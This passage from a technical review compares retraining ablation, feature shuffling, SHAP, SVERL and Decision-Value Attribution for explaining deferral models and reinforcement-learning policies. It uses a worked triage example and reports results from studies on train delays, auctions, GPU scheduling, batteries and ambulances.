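After retraining, A matters more than C for squared error but less for policy gain. Without A, the system decides wrongly only when B is misleading and no specialist is free, which happens in 5% of cases and lowers the gain by an average of 2 in each. Without C, it wrongly keeps 25% of cases, each of which lowers the gain by 0.5. Squared error gives a lot of weight to A's large effect on g, even in cases where that effect doesn't change the decision. An operator who wants to know which data feed to protect should therefore measure the loss in policy gain, either alone or alongside the change in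 squared error.

Shuffling ranks A first on both measures. With A shuffled, the policy gain is 1.375, worse than the 1.5 from deferring every case, because the system keeps acting on a scrambled signal. Shuffling therefore gives a fair estimate of the damage if the confidence readings became corrupted and nobody noticed, but not of what the readings are worth to an operator who could retrain.

Losses in policy gain also don't sum to the total gain the way Shapley values do. With all three inputs, the policy's value is 1.875 per case, 0.375 more than the 1.5 from deferring everything. Removing the category of A and B lowers the value by 0.375, and removing only C lowers it by 0.125, for a sum of 0.5. C adds nothing by itself, because a system given only C defers every case. It becomes useful when the system can also use the first model's confidence.

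The choice between two ordinary error measures can also reverse a ranking. *RIDE* (2026), an open benchmark for predicting train delays on the Belgian railway network, ablates eight feature categories in a neural network. It removes one category at a time, retrains the network with three random seeds and measures the errors in seconds.

| Category removed | Change in average absolute error | Change in root-mean-square error |
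|---|---|---|
| Past delays | +4.26 | +4.34 |
| Planned timings | +3.83 | +9.63 |
| Local network conditions | +1.47 | +1.36 |
| Event types | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Station embeddings | +0.45 | −0.34 |
| Time of the prediction | +0.44 | +0.51 |
| Weather | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| Train information | −0.03 | −0.46 |

Past delays rank first by average absolute error, and planned timings rank first by root-mean-square error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily. The researchers suggest that planned timings matter more for limiting extreme errors. The result for weather does not rule out an effect on trains because, as the researchers point out, the time features already capture seasonal patterns and past delays may already reflect bad weather.

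### What else changes when a model is retrained

Deleting a category removes its information but also shrinks the input and therefore the network. A smaller network can fit less, which may hurt performance, but it may also overfit less, which may help. Settings that suited the full model, such as the strength of regularization (penalties and other methods that discourage overfitting), may not suit the reduced one. *RIDE* chose a new training length for each ablation and kept every other setting fixed. It warns that the results for station embeddings, the long lists of numbers that represent stations, therefore reflect more than lost information. The same applies to event types, though less strongly.

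One remedy is to keep the column but destroy its information before retraining. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* describes an earlier study that trained one random forest on the original data and another on data with a shuffled column, then compared their predictions. Both forests had the same number of inputs, and the second was never given combinations unlike its training data. However, a model can overfit the shuffled column, which is now noise. A column of zeros avoids that problem but leaves the weights attached to it unused. Choosing new settings for every reduced model is fairer than either, but it multiplies the computation required.

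Training also involves chance. Neural networks usually start from random weights and see their data in random order, so two runs with identical inputs end with different errors. A random seed fixes these choices, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much they matter. If a score has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard deviation of s × √(2/n). The root-mean-square error of the full *RIDE* network has a standard deviation of 1.06 seconds between runs. If a reduced network varies equally, the difference between the two networks has a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds with one run of each and about 0.9 seconds with three. The increase of 9.63 seconds is far larger than either value, but the apparent improvements of 0.13 to 0.46 seconds are well below both.

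Analysts should also compare SHAP scores across seeds, since *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that rankings of highly correlated features flip between seeds. Repeating seeds captures only the noise from training. A small or unusual test set can make one model look better in every run, so an analyst should also vary the data split or calculate an uncertainty interval for the difference between the two models' errors.

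Kang (2026), in *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, reports an ablation in which removing features seems to improve the model. In these auctions people bid on bundles of goods, and finding the most valuable set of compatible bids is hard. A fast method that accepts the highest bids first often does well but sometimes fails badly. Kang trained a small network to predict, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the fast method would fall short, so that difficult auctions could go to a stronger solver that needs more computation. The network is therefore a deferral model, with the stronger solver as the expert.

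The network has 20 features in six categories. Kang set one category at a time to zero and retrained with three seeds. The full network had an average absolute error of 0.0336, and five of the six removals lowered it, to 0.0322 at best. Removing irrelevant or redundant features can reduce overfitting, but these improvements are too small to establish that any category does harm. Three runs of the full network elsewhere in the paper have errors ranging from 0.032 to 0.035. The results support Kang's conclusion that no single category is necessary.

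Shuffling gave very different results for the same model. By this measure, the three most important features were the average bid value, the spread of bid values and the spread of bid value relative to capacity. Shuffling the average bid value added 0.013 to the squared error, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 0.11. Yet all three features belong to the two categories whose removal lowered the error the most. The trained network depended heavily on these features, but a retrained network could get the same information from others.

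A feature can be nearly sufficient by itself and still unnecessary when the others are available. In a separate test in the paper, a simple threshold on how unevenly bids are spread over the goods sent 99 of 100 auctions to the right solver. Yet the network could also lose the bid-density category, which includes that measure, without any increase in error.

### SHAP and ablation on the same data

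SHAP scores do not reflect whether the model's output is correct, whereas a retraining ablation measures performance. *Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction* (2026) notes that a feature can have a high SHAP value and still be removable. The triage system is a mild example, because SHAP ranks A above C, but retraining the policy without C reduces performance more than retraining it without A.

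Two other studies from 2026 ran both ablation and SHAP on the same feature categories, a comparison that neither Kang nor *RIDE* makes. In *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Zhang and Liao (2026) analyzed records from an Alibaba computing cluster where 52.7% of jobs received processors but never became ready to run. They trained a tree-based model to predict which jobs would become ready, using nine features in five categories. They computed SHAP values in path-dependent mode on 20,000 test records and summed the absolute SHAP values of the features in each category. They then retrained the model without each category and measured the change in AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen job that became ready above one that didn't. The full model had an AUC of 0.8167, compared with 0.5 for chance.

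| Category | Number of features | SHAP total | Loss of AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job profile | 4 | 0.987 | 0.0328 |
| Duration | 1 | 0.661 | 0.0669 |
| GPU model | 1 | 0.471 | 0.0409 |
| Scheduling and concurrency | 2 | 0.286 | 0.0133 |
| Request size | 1 | 0.175 | 0.0098 |

SHAP ranks job profile first, while the ablation ranks duration first. Zhang and Liao say this is because SHAP totals grow with the number of features in a category, and the ablation result depends on whether other features can replace the missing ones. The SHAP totals grow this way because Zhang and Liao took the absolute value for each feature before adding. If one job-profile feature raises a score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the category's total grows by 0.6, although the two features together leave the score unchanged. Adding the signed values within each case before taking the absolute value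 would avoid this. Dividing by the number of features would not be a good correction, because a category with one strong feature and three useless ones would then look weak.

Another of their results suggests that substitution is not the main explanation. A model trained on job profile alone reached an AUC of only 0.6152, below those trained on GPU model alone (0.6222) and duration alone (0.6567). If job profile were a strong category that others could replace, it should have done well alone, as the near-copies did in the simulation by Au and colleagues. Its first place under SHAP therefore probably comes more from how the totals were added, or from changes in the score that do little to separate the two kinds of jobs.

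Zhang and Liao sensibly base their conclusions on where the rankings agree, which is that the same three categories lead and request size comes last. But both rankings concern predictions rather than scheduling. When Zhang and Liao admitted jobs in order of predicted readiness, the share of processors held by jobs that never ran fell from 43.64% to 27.15%, which was 65.1% of the possible improvement. A rule that looked up past readiness by job type and duration achieved 38.5% of the possible improvement. To learn what each category contributes to the schedule, an operator would have to repeat the ablation and measure the share of processors held by jobs that never ran.

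*Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 3,632 Chinese shares. Its XGBoost model uses 13 features to predict whether a share will beat the median return in a given month. The researchers trained the model on 60 months of data, tested it on the next month, then moved forward and repeated this for 55 test months. The SHAP totals below are sums of the paper's published values for single features.

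| Category | Number of features | SHAP total | Change in AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 3 | 0.180 | −0.0032 |
| Turnover | 1 | 0.109 | −0.0037 |
| Company size | 1 | 0.109 | −0.0092 |
| Profitability | 2 | 0.097 | −0.0051 |
| Valuation ratios | 4 | 0.071 | +0.0009 |
| Volatility | 1 | 0.052 | +0.0004 |
| Current return | 1 | 0.043 | −0.0015 |

Han and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.54 between the SHAP and ablation rankings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They interpret the differences as showing which features have substitutes. Turnover, a measure of how actively people trade a share, has the highest SHAP value of any single feature but ranks third in the ablation, so they conclude that momentum and volatility can partly replace it. Company size ranks first in the ablation, and they conclude that no other feature can replace it.

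The idea is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. With only seven categories, two unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, more than a fifth of the time. Category size also matters, since momentum ranks first in the SHAP totals, ahead of turnover, but its total is the sum of three features. The changes in AUC are also small. The full model scored only 0.547, and other training settings with all 13 features gave values between 0.544 and 0.549. That range is wider than the loss from removing turnover or momentum and about equal to the loss from removing profitability. Only removing company size caused a clearly larger loss. To test whether momentum and volatility can replace turnover, the researchers could remove all three together and see whether the loss exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

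SHAP rankings and retraining results often broadly agree. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) examined models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. Removing the features with the highest SHAP scores and retraining reduced the AUC more than removing the same number of random features. This held for every number of features tested, with all three seeds and on both datasets. The comparison supports SHAP as a rough guide to which features a retrained model would perform worse without. It is a weak test, though, because a ranking can beat random choice and still put the top two features in the wrong order, or include two features when a retrained model needs only one of them.

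## Explaining an action, a value estimate or an outcome

Every attribution divides a number among features. For a learned decision policy, that number can represent the policy's choice of an action, its estimated return or the return it actually achieves. A feature can matter for one of these explanation targets and be irrelevant to another.

The shares of g in the triage example explain the system's estimate. To explain its action, an analyst can instead divide the probability of deferring among the inputs. Under marginal removal, a coalition's payoff is the proportion of filled-in rows in which the system defers. With no inputs known, that proportion is 0.75. When A, B and C are all 1, revealing either A or C alone raises it to 1, because the system always defers when the first model's confidence is low or a specialist is free. Whichever of the two is revealed first adds 0.25 and the other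 adds nothing, so A and C get 0.125 each. B gets 0.

A's share of the estimate is twice C's (2 versus 1), but their shares of the action are equal because either input alone is enough to determine it. When all three inputs are 0, A's share of the estimate is −2 and C's is −1. Their shares of the action are again equal, at −0.375 each, because the system keeps the answer only if both A and C are 0. Neither set of shares shows whether the decision was good.

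### Payoffs for behaviour, prediction and outcome

The first researchers to use Shapley values to explain reinforcement learning mostly ran SHAP on a policy or a value function. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that nobody had worked out what the results meant, and proposed a framework called SVERL. Their extended version, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), defines a separate payoff function for each of three targets.

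| Target | Payoff of a coalition in state s |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Average probability of a given action, over the states that match s on the known features |
| Prediction | Average value estimate, over the same states |
| Outcome | Expected return from s if the policy sees only the known features whenever it is in s, and sees everything in other states |

The averages weight each state by how often the policy visits it, so SVERL normally uses conditional removal. The outcome payoff also needs a policy that can act without the missing features, which SVERL builds from the behaviour payoff. If the original policy goes left in 70% of the visited states that match the known features, the restricted policy goes left with probability 0.7. Of all policies that see only those features, this one has the action probabilities closest to the original's, measured by average squared difference.

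SVERL measures how much the existing policy relies on a feature, as shuffling does. Beechey and colleagues decided against training a new policy for every coalition, which would be the counterpart of a retraining ablation, because training may not converge when features are missing, and because a new policy may have little to do with the original if the original was never optimal.

The framework also corrects a mistake in some earlier studies, which applied SHAP to the number that labels an action. If 0 means north, 1 means east and 2 means south, the average of north and south is east, which makes no sense. The framework averages action probabilities instead.

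A small driving problem shows how explanations of an action, a value estimate and an outcome can differ. A car follows road signs that give a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives 10 miles, although the road to the left is equally short. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the trip. Each move has a reward of −1, and arriving has a reward of 10.

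| Junction and target | All known | Nothing known | Direction's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First: predicted return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| First: achieved return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Second: probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second: predicted return | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second: achieved return | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

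At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns and lowers the predicted return, because it shows that the car is still far away. It does not affect the achieved return, since both roads are equally good. At the second junction, a car that turned at random would get a return of 9 half the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 4. With the sign it always gets 9, so the sign adds 5 to the average return.

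Distance gets as much credit as direction throughout, even though the car only follows the arrows. On this route a 10-mile sign always points right, so the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. Marginal removal would give direction the whole 0.5 for the first turn and distance nothing. Beechey and colleagues accept marginal removal as an alternative but prefer conditional removal, because marginal removal can create states that never occur. They add that a trained network rarely ignores an input entirely. That may be true, but the table would still mislead someone who wants to know which inputs this car's program uses.

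### Credit in the estimate but not in the outcome

The 2023 paper illustrates its main point with a four-square grid in which the agent should always move north. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the value of moving north is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. The features are the column x and the row y.

In a lower square, the predicted return is 8.5 when neither coordinate is known. Learning the row (y) lowers it to 8, whether or not the column (x) is already known, and learning the column changes nothing. The attributions for the value estimate are therefore −0.5 for y and 0 for x. But the agent goes north whichever coordinates it knows, so it always achieves a return of 8, and both coordinates get 0 for performance.

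The −0.5 correctly describes the estimate, because the row shows how far away the goal is. It misleads only if a reader takes it as evidence that the agent needs to know its row.

Tic-Tac-Toe shows the opposite error. A perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value estimate is 0 in every position and no square gets any credit. But when the player must block, hiding the opponent's two marks could make the player miss the block and lose, so the outcome attribution gives those two squares the most credit.

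Information can also get negative credit for the outcome, but in another grid both coordinates get positive credit. The agent there should go east from one of its two starting squares and north from every other square it visits. If it goes north from the square where it should go east, it hits a wall, receives a reward of −1 and tries again. With neither coordinate known, the restricted policy goes east one time in seven, so it needs seven attempts on average, and its return falls from 6 to 0. Knowing only y raises the chance to one in three and the return to 4. Knowing only x identifies the square and restores the return to 6. Averaging over the two orders in which the coordinates can be added gives x a credit of 4 and y a credit of 2.

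From the other starting square, where north is correct, learning only y lowers the chance of going north from 6/7 to 2/3. The share of y is about −0.17, although y is perfectly accurate. The restricted policy does worse because it averages over a set of squares in which east is correct more often.

These losses depend on how the restricted policy behaves. It has no memory, so it can walk into the same wall repeatedly. An agent that had lost its coordinates but remembered the last bump would try another direction and lose much less than 6.

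Prediction shares sometimes match behaviour. In a dice game in the 2025 paper, the player wants a total of at least 10 and may re-roll either die. In all 36 states, a die gets a negative share of the predicted return exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. For example, in a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 gets −0.22 and the 6 gets 0.23. The shares match the policy here because the player can replace each low die directly. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, by contrast, the clue after the first guess leaves two possible codes. The clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for the achieved return, because it helps the player choose that guess and improves that return. It gets negative credit for the predicted return, because a different clue would have left only one code.

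SVERL does not directly show why a policy prefers one action to another. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by dividing up the difference between the values of two actions.

### The Taxi results and a mistaken explanation

Taxi is a standard test problem in which an agent drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them. The state has four features: the taxi's x and y coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, +20 for a correct delivery and −10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place.

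Beechey and colleagues examined two states under an optimal policy. In one, the taxi is driving south to collect the passenger. The passenger's location gets the most credit for the action, x and y get similar amounts, and the destination gets a small negative share. This share is probably negative because a policy given the destination but not the passenger's location may drive to the destination too early. For the achieved return, x gets more credit than y. For the predicted return, y and the passenger's location have negative shares, because the taxi is not yet in the passenger's row and nobody is on board.

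In the other state, the passenger is in the taxi. The passenger's location and destination now receive similar attributions for the action and the largest attributions for the outcome. The passenger's location, which lowered the predicted return before the pick-up, now raises it.

The 2023 paper reported that y mattered more than x for performance and explained that a taxi that knows x but not y might attempt a pick-up in the wrong place and incur the penalty. The 2025 paper reports that the researchers had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their explanation sounded convincing because it was true of some coalitions, but a Shapley value averages over all of them. Experts found a good reason for the wrong ranking in a problem with only four features, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

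It is better to test an explanation of an attribution by checking a prediction that follows from it. In Minesweeper, Beechey and colleagues found negative outcome shares for unopened squares that contained mines. One possible reason was that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They then calculated each square's share of the probability that the agent would open that square. These shares were positive, which is consistent with the explanation.

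### FastSVERL

Exact SVERL calculations are slow in large problems because every coalition needs an average over all states. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) replace these calculations with neural networks in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FastSVERL, learns in two stages.

In the first stage, networks learn the payoffs. For behaviour, a network receives a state in which an impossible value replaces the unknown features, and learns to predict the original policy's action probabilities for the full state. Many states look the same after this masking, so the network minimizes its squared error by predicting the average of their action probabilities, which is the payoff SVERL needs. A similar network learns the payoffs for value estimates.

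Outcomes are harder to explain because each pair of state and coalition defines a different restricted policy. To cover all the pairs, FastSVERL trains one value function that takes the explained state and the coalition as extra inputs. The method can gather new experience with the restricted policies or reuse records from the agent's own training. Reusing records was faster in the tests, but the records must include the states that a restricted policy would reach.

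In the second stage, another network learns to estimate every feature's share from a state, using the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP. These shares may not add up to the right total, so FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the features. Once trained, the network can estimate the shares for a new state in one pass.

Stored experience often comes from an earlier policy, which visited different states from the one an analyst wants to explain. To correct for this, FastSVERL weights each stored state by

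weight = probability of the recorded action under the current policy ÷ its probability under the policy that took it

An action that the current policy takes with probability 0.9 and the old one took with probability 0.3 therefore counts three times. In Mastermind, this weighting gave a lower error than unweighted data but a higher error than fresh data from the current policy. The remaining gap is unsurprising because how often a policy reaches a state depends on all its earlier actions, and the weight uses only one. Weighting also cannot add states that the old policy never visited.

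The networks can also learn alongside a changing policy. Errors jumped when the agent improved quickly if there were only one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50, which required much more computation.

Beechey and Şimşek measured accuracy in a small version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where they could calculate exact answers. The mean squared errors for behaviour payoffs, outcome payoffs and outcome shares were all below 0.01. Errors in the payoffs carried over into the shares. Whether this is accurate enough depends on the target. For probabilities, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, and the action shares in the triage example are only 0.125.

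Beechey and Şimşek also ran three much larger versions, with 24 to 36 features and, in the largest, at least 280 billion states. The behaviour payoff network needed 1.1 to 1.3 million training updates and the network for the shares needed 0.7 to 0.8 million, with no clear increase as the game grew. These figures count updates until training levelled off. The accuracy of the shares is unknown because exact answers cannot be computed at that size. A low training error for the second network means only that it reproduces the first network's payoffs, including their mistakes. In a different test, on a grid where the researchers could vary the number of states and features separately, the updates needed to reach a fixed error rose with the number of states and hardly changed with the number of features. They did not record running times or hardware, so the time and money required are unknown.

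They also tried leaving out the payoff network for behaviour. For each payoff used in training, this version draws one visited state that matches the known features and takes the policy's action probability in that state. A single draw is noisy but correct on average. In the small game, this halved the total training and matched the accuracy of a network trained on exact payoffs.

### Attributing the value of a decision

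Many systems make a forecast and then pass it to an optimizer, a program that searches for the best decision given that forecast. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues designed Decision-Value Attribution (DVA) for these systems in June 2026. For each coalition, DVA averages the model's forecasts over background rows, gives the average forecast to the optimizer and works out what the resulting decision is worth:

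payoff of S = value of the decision made with the features in S − value of the decision made with no features

The Shapley values of this payoff have the units of the decision, such as dollars of profit.

The method relies on decision regions, each of which is the set of all forecasts for which the optimizer returns the same decision. A feature can receive credit only when it moves the forecast into another region.

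In the triage example, the decision rule defers if the average g is above zero. Deferring is worth the case's own g, and deciding now is worth 0. With no inputs known, the average g is 1.5, so the rule defers. When A, B and C are all 1, every coalition leads to deferral, so every input gets a decision-value share of 0. The estimate shares of 2 and 1 describe changes in the average g that don't change the decision.

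When all three inputs are 0, deferring loses 1.5. Knowing A lowers the average g to −0.5, so the rule decides now and avoids the loss. Knowing only C lowers the average to 0.5, so the rule still defers. A therefore gets 1.5 and C gets 0, though their shares of the estimate are −2 and −1. The table gives the shares of A and C, in that order, for every combination, and B's share is always 0.

| A | C | g | Shares of the estimate | Shares of the probability of deferring | Shares of decision value |
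|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 2 and 1 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2 and −1 | 0.375 and −0.125 | 0 and 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 and 1 | −0.125 and 0.375 | −0.25 and 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −2 and −1 | −0.375 and −0.375 | 1.5 and 0 |

In the third row, with A alone, the rule would decide now and give up a gain of 0.5. Adding C prevents this, so A's attribution is −0.25 and C's is +0.25.

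A's decision value averages 0.3125 over all cases, and C's averages 0.0625. They add up to 0.375, the amount by which the triage system beats a rule that defers every case. The retraining ablation ranked C above A. DVA ranks A higher because it keeps the trained formula, which cannot use B in place of A.

Attributions from SVERL's outcome payoff differ from DVA's even with the same removal rule. When all inputs are 0, SVERL attributes 0.5625 each to A and C. If only C is known, SVERL averages the actions and defers half the time, while DVA averages the forecasts first and always defers. Their baselines also differ, because with no inputs known SVERL's policy defers 75% of the time and DVA's rule always defers. DVA is the more natural choice for a system that optimizes against an average forecast, but a policy that outputs action probabilities directly has no forecast to average.

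### Believed value and realized value

DVA can value a decision in two ways. Pre-DVA uses the model's full forecast, so it measures a feature's contribution according to that forecast and is available before the outcome is known. Post-DVA uses the actual outcome.

In the triage example, g equals the true expected gain, so the two agree on average, but they differ if g is wrong. Suppose the engineer has changed the first model so that it never reports being unsure. In a case where it should have reported being unsure and no specialist is free, A is 0 and g is −1.5, but deferring would actually gain 2.5. Using the old background data, pre-DVA assigns A a value of +1.5 for preventing a deferral, while post-DVA assigns it −2.5.

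Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues looked for such disagreements in a battery study. Their models used eight weather and calendar features to forecast 24 hourly electricity prices in Southern California, and an optimizer then scheduled when to charge and discharge the battery. They trained 25 XGBoost models with different settings and calculated DVA over 364 validation days. The table shows five of the features, with average absolute values in dollars per megawatt-hour.

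| Feature | Believed value | Realized value | Believed helpful but actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wind speed | 2.64 | 2.31 | 44.3% |
| Day of week | 1.77 | 2.40 | 29.7% |
| Mean temperature | 7.12 | 4.32 | 24.6% |
| Mean solar irradiance | 3.77 | 3.34 | 24.2% |
| Minimum temperature | 3.20 | 2.22 | 16.5% |

Wind speed stands out because in 44.3% of the explained cases, the model's forecast implied that wind information had improved the schedule when it had actually made the schedule worse. One possible reason is that all the weather data came from Los Angeles airport, which may not represent wind across the region well.

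The researchers then used post-DVA to choose which feature to mask, replacing its effect with an average over background data. They chose a feature only if its realized value was reliably negative on the validation days and large enough to matter. This rule selected a feature in 23 of the 25 models, and in 22 of those it was wind speed. On 101 later test days, masking the feature improved the schedule in 21 of the 23 models, by an average of $1.63 per megawatt-hour. That is about 15% of the average gap of $10.86 between the full models and a schedule made with perfect knowledge of prices.

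The comparison method was SAGE, which uses Shapley values to divide a model's prediction error among its features. Masking the feature SAGE identified gave more accurate price forecasts, but masking the feature DVA identified gave better schedules in 18 of 23 models, by $1.10 on average. This is good evidence that reducing forecast error and improving decisions can require different changes. The evidence is weaker than 23 independent comparisons would provide, because all the models share the same data and the same 101 test days, which run only from late January to early May.

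### When forecasts cannot change the decision

The other study concerns ambulances in Manhattan. A model forecasts the next hour's emergency calls in 45 zones, and an optimizer chooses where to station ambulances to cover as many calls as possible. The researchers varied the number of stations and the radius each one covers. These percentages of calls covered follow from the paper's decomposition.

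| Radius | 3 stations | 5 stations | 8 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 26.7% | 39.5% | 55.4% |
| 2 km | 71.4% | 90.1% | 100.0% |
| 3 km | 94.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When the radius is 3 km, or when it is 2 km and there are eight stations, forecasts make almost no difference because nearly any reasonable plan covers everyone. With a 2 km radius and three stations, more than a quarter of calls remain uncovered, yet the features still get almost no credit. Changing which features were known altered the chosen stations in only 0.44% of evaluations, because the same three sites were nearly always best. A manager who saw only the coverage figure might pay for a better forecasting model, even though a fourth or fifth station would help far more.

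Forecasts affect the plan when the radius is 1 km, or when it is 2 km with five stations. In these cases, the most useful input is the average number of calls in each zone at that hour over the previous eight weeks. With a radius of 1 km and eight stations, planning with a perfect forecast would raise the share of calls covered by 17.1 percentage points, so better information would be useful.

DVA can also treat the radius and the number of stations as players in the game. Starting from three stations and a 1 km radius, widening the radius to 2 km adds 44.7 points and adding two stations adds 12.7. Making both changes adds 63.4, which is 5.9 more than the sum of the separate gains. If the radius is widened to 3 km instead, the combined gain is less than the sum, because the wider radius already covers most calls.

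Exact DVA can be slow because each coalition needs its own optimization. The ambulance study had eight feature categories, which gave 256 coalitions for each hour. Sampling 16 orderings of the categories took about a third of the exact running time and identified the same top category in 96% of runs.

Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues also tested how quickly decision value recovers when features are added in order of importance. DVA's order scored 0.631 for batteries and 0.801 for ambulances, while the order from SHAP on the forecasts scored 0.475 and 0.656. Post-DVA has an advantage in this test because it already uses the realized values that the test measures. For batteries, ranking features by the decision value lost when each one is removed scored 0.599, which is too close to DVA's score to tell the two apart with 30 test samples.

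### Long sequences of actions

SVERL's outcome payoff follows the consequences of a restricted decision to the end of the episode, but it restores full information as soon as the agent leaves the explained state. It can therefore miss a feature that matters at several points. Suppose a self-driving car can leave a motorway at either of two equally good exits, each with a sign marking the destination. If the car misses the first sign, it reads the second and loses nothing, so the first sign gets no credit. The car normally takes the first exit and never reaches the second. Yet a car that could read neither sign might drive past both exits.

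The same problem arises in the deferral system that Saketos and colleagues studied, where every deferred query lengthens the experts' queue. Losing the confidence reading for a whole day could fill the queue with easy queries and delay the hard ones. The total harm would be greater than the sum of the small harms from losing the reading for one query at a time.

The 2023 version of SVERL included a payoff that hides features in every state. In the grid where the agent should go east from one starting square, it gave x a total of 1.43 and y 0.64, averaged over the states the policy visits. This payoff is closer to what an engineer wants to know about a sensor that might fail permanently. But it no longer shows when the sensor matters, and the restricted policy may reach states that the original never visits, where no data supports its averaged actions.

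Averaging single-state shares, whether signed or absolute, does not show how one action sets up the next. Signed shares can also cancel out. Beechey and colleagues prove that under conditional removal, every feature's signed share of an action probability or a value estimate averages exactly zero over the states the policy visits. Outcome shares can have a nonzero average, but the researchers leave open what it means. Averaging absolute shares avoids the cancellation. One way to check whether a summary has kept the important parts is to rebuild a simple policy from it and compare its actions with the original policy's.

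Attributions to the current state can also miss the observation that started a sequence of events. Suppose a treatment policy responds to a patient's fever on Monday and the patient is stable on Tuesday. An explanation of Tuesday's predicted return covers only the features in Tuesday's state, so Monday's temperature receives no attribution unless that state includes it.

DVA accounts for a sequence of actions only if the optimizer plans them as one decision. The battery optimizer plans 24 hours together, so a weather feature can get credit for charging at noon when the benefit comes in the evening. The ambulance optimizer solves each hour separately and does not penalize moving vehicles. A feature that makes the best stations change every hour could therefore get credit every hour, even if the resulting plans move ambulances back and forth across Manhattan all day.

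## Explaining models that estimate the value of deferring a decision

The value of deferring a decision is the difference between the expected outcome of deferring and the expected outcome of deciding now, so a feature that strongly affects both can receive an attribution of zero when its effects cancel.

### How these models work

The most direct design estimates the value of each option and subtracts one estimate from the other. Treatment-effect research uses this approach, and *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes two common versions. A T-learner fits one model to patients who received a treatment and another to patients who didn't, and the analyst subtracts their predictions. An S-learner is a single model with the treatment as an extra input, and the analyst runs it with the treatment switched on and then off. An S-learner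 may barely use the treatment input, which pulls the estimated effects towards zero. A T-learner's two models make separate errors, which need not cancel in the subtraction.

In an optimal stopping problem, a decision-maker watches a system that changes at random and chooses in each period whether to stop and collect a reward now or continue for an uncertain later one (Ciocan and Mišić, 2018, *Interpretable Optimal Stopping*). A transplant patient faces this choice with every organ offered. The expected reward from continuing is the continuation value, and subtracting the reward for stopping now gives the value of deferral. Calculating the continuation value exactly is rarely practical in large problems. A standard method (Longstaff and Schwartz, 2001) simulates many possible futures and uses regression to estimate it from the current state.

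Other systems estimate neither value and instead train a classifier to decide when to hand over the decision. The meaning of the classifier's score depends on its training labels, which may record something other than the gain from deferring.

### Sequential Learning-to-Defer

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* introduced a rule for problems with many steps, called Sequential Learning-to-Defer. It starts with a fixed automated policy and records of experts' past decisions, and at each step it compares two plans. In one, the expert takes the current step. In the other, the automated policy takes it. From the next step on, both plans follow the same mixture of expert and machine, because the system can still defer later. The system defers now if

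P(worth of acting now < worth of deferring now − c) > τ

where c is the cost of using the expert and τ is a threshold. Since both plans allow for later deferrals, the rule tests whether deferring now is better than putting off deferral by one step. It can therefore call the expert before anything has gone wrong, if leaving the machine in charge would probably make later outcomes worse.

The probability reflects uncertainty about how the environment behaves. The method draws many models of the environment that are consistent with the records, calculates both values in each model and counts how often deferring has the higher value. It works backwards from the last step because the value of a step depends on what happens after it. The models can also change over time, as a hospital's patients or treatment protocols might.

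This rule considers how often deferring is better, but not by how much. Suppose the method draws ten models, and deferring gains 0.2 after costs in six of them and loses 2 in the other four. With τ at 0.5, the system defers even though the average gain is −0.68. The attribution should therefore explain the probability that deferring is better, because the average gain did not determine the action. The researchers explain deferrals by splitting the uncertainty about the long-term outcome into a part that comes from the model and a part that no model could remove, rather than by dividing credit among features.

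Later work refines parts of this comparison. The queueing model of Saketos and colleagues replaces a constant cost with one that rises as more cases wait for the experts. Gutman and colleagues add uncertainty about unrecorded causes. Lin and colleagues distinguish the probability that a software agent will fail from its "intervention advantage", which concerns whether stepping in now would change the outcome. Sequential Learning-to-Defer accounts for this distinction because it compares two values, but a classifier trained only to predict failure does not.

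### Subtracting the shares

Additivity determines how the attributions of the two options relate to the attribution of their difference. For any coalition, the average value of deferral equals the average worth of deferring minus the average worth of acting. What a feature adds to a coalition splits in the same way, and so does the average over all orders:

share of the value of deferral = share of the worth of deferring − share of the worth of acting

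This holds for marginal and conditional removal, provided that both calculations use the same removal rule and the same background data.

In the triage example, let a fourth input, D, be yes when a case is severe. D is yes half the time and is unrelated to the other inputs. Two models estimate what each choice is worth:

worth of acting = 10 − 4A − 3D

worth of deferring = 8.5 + 2C − 3D

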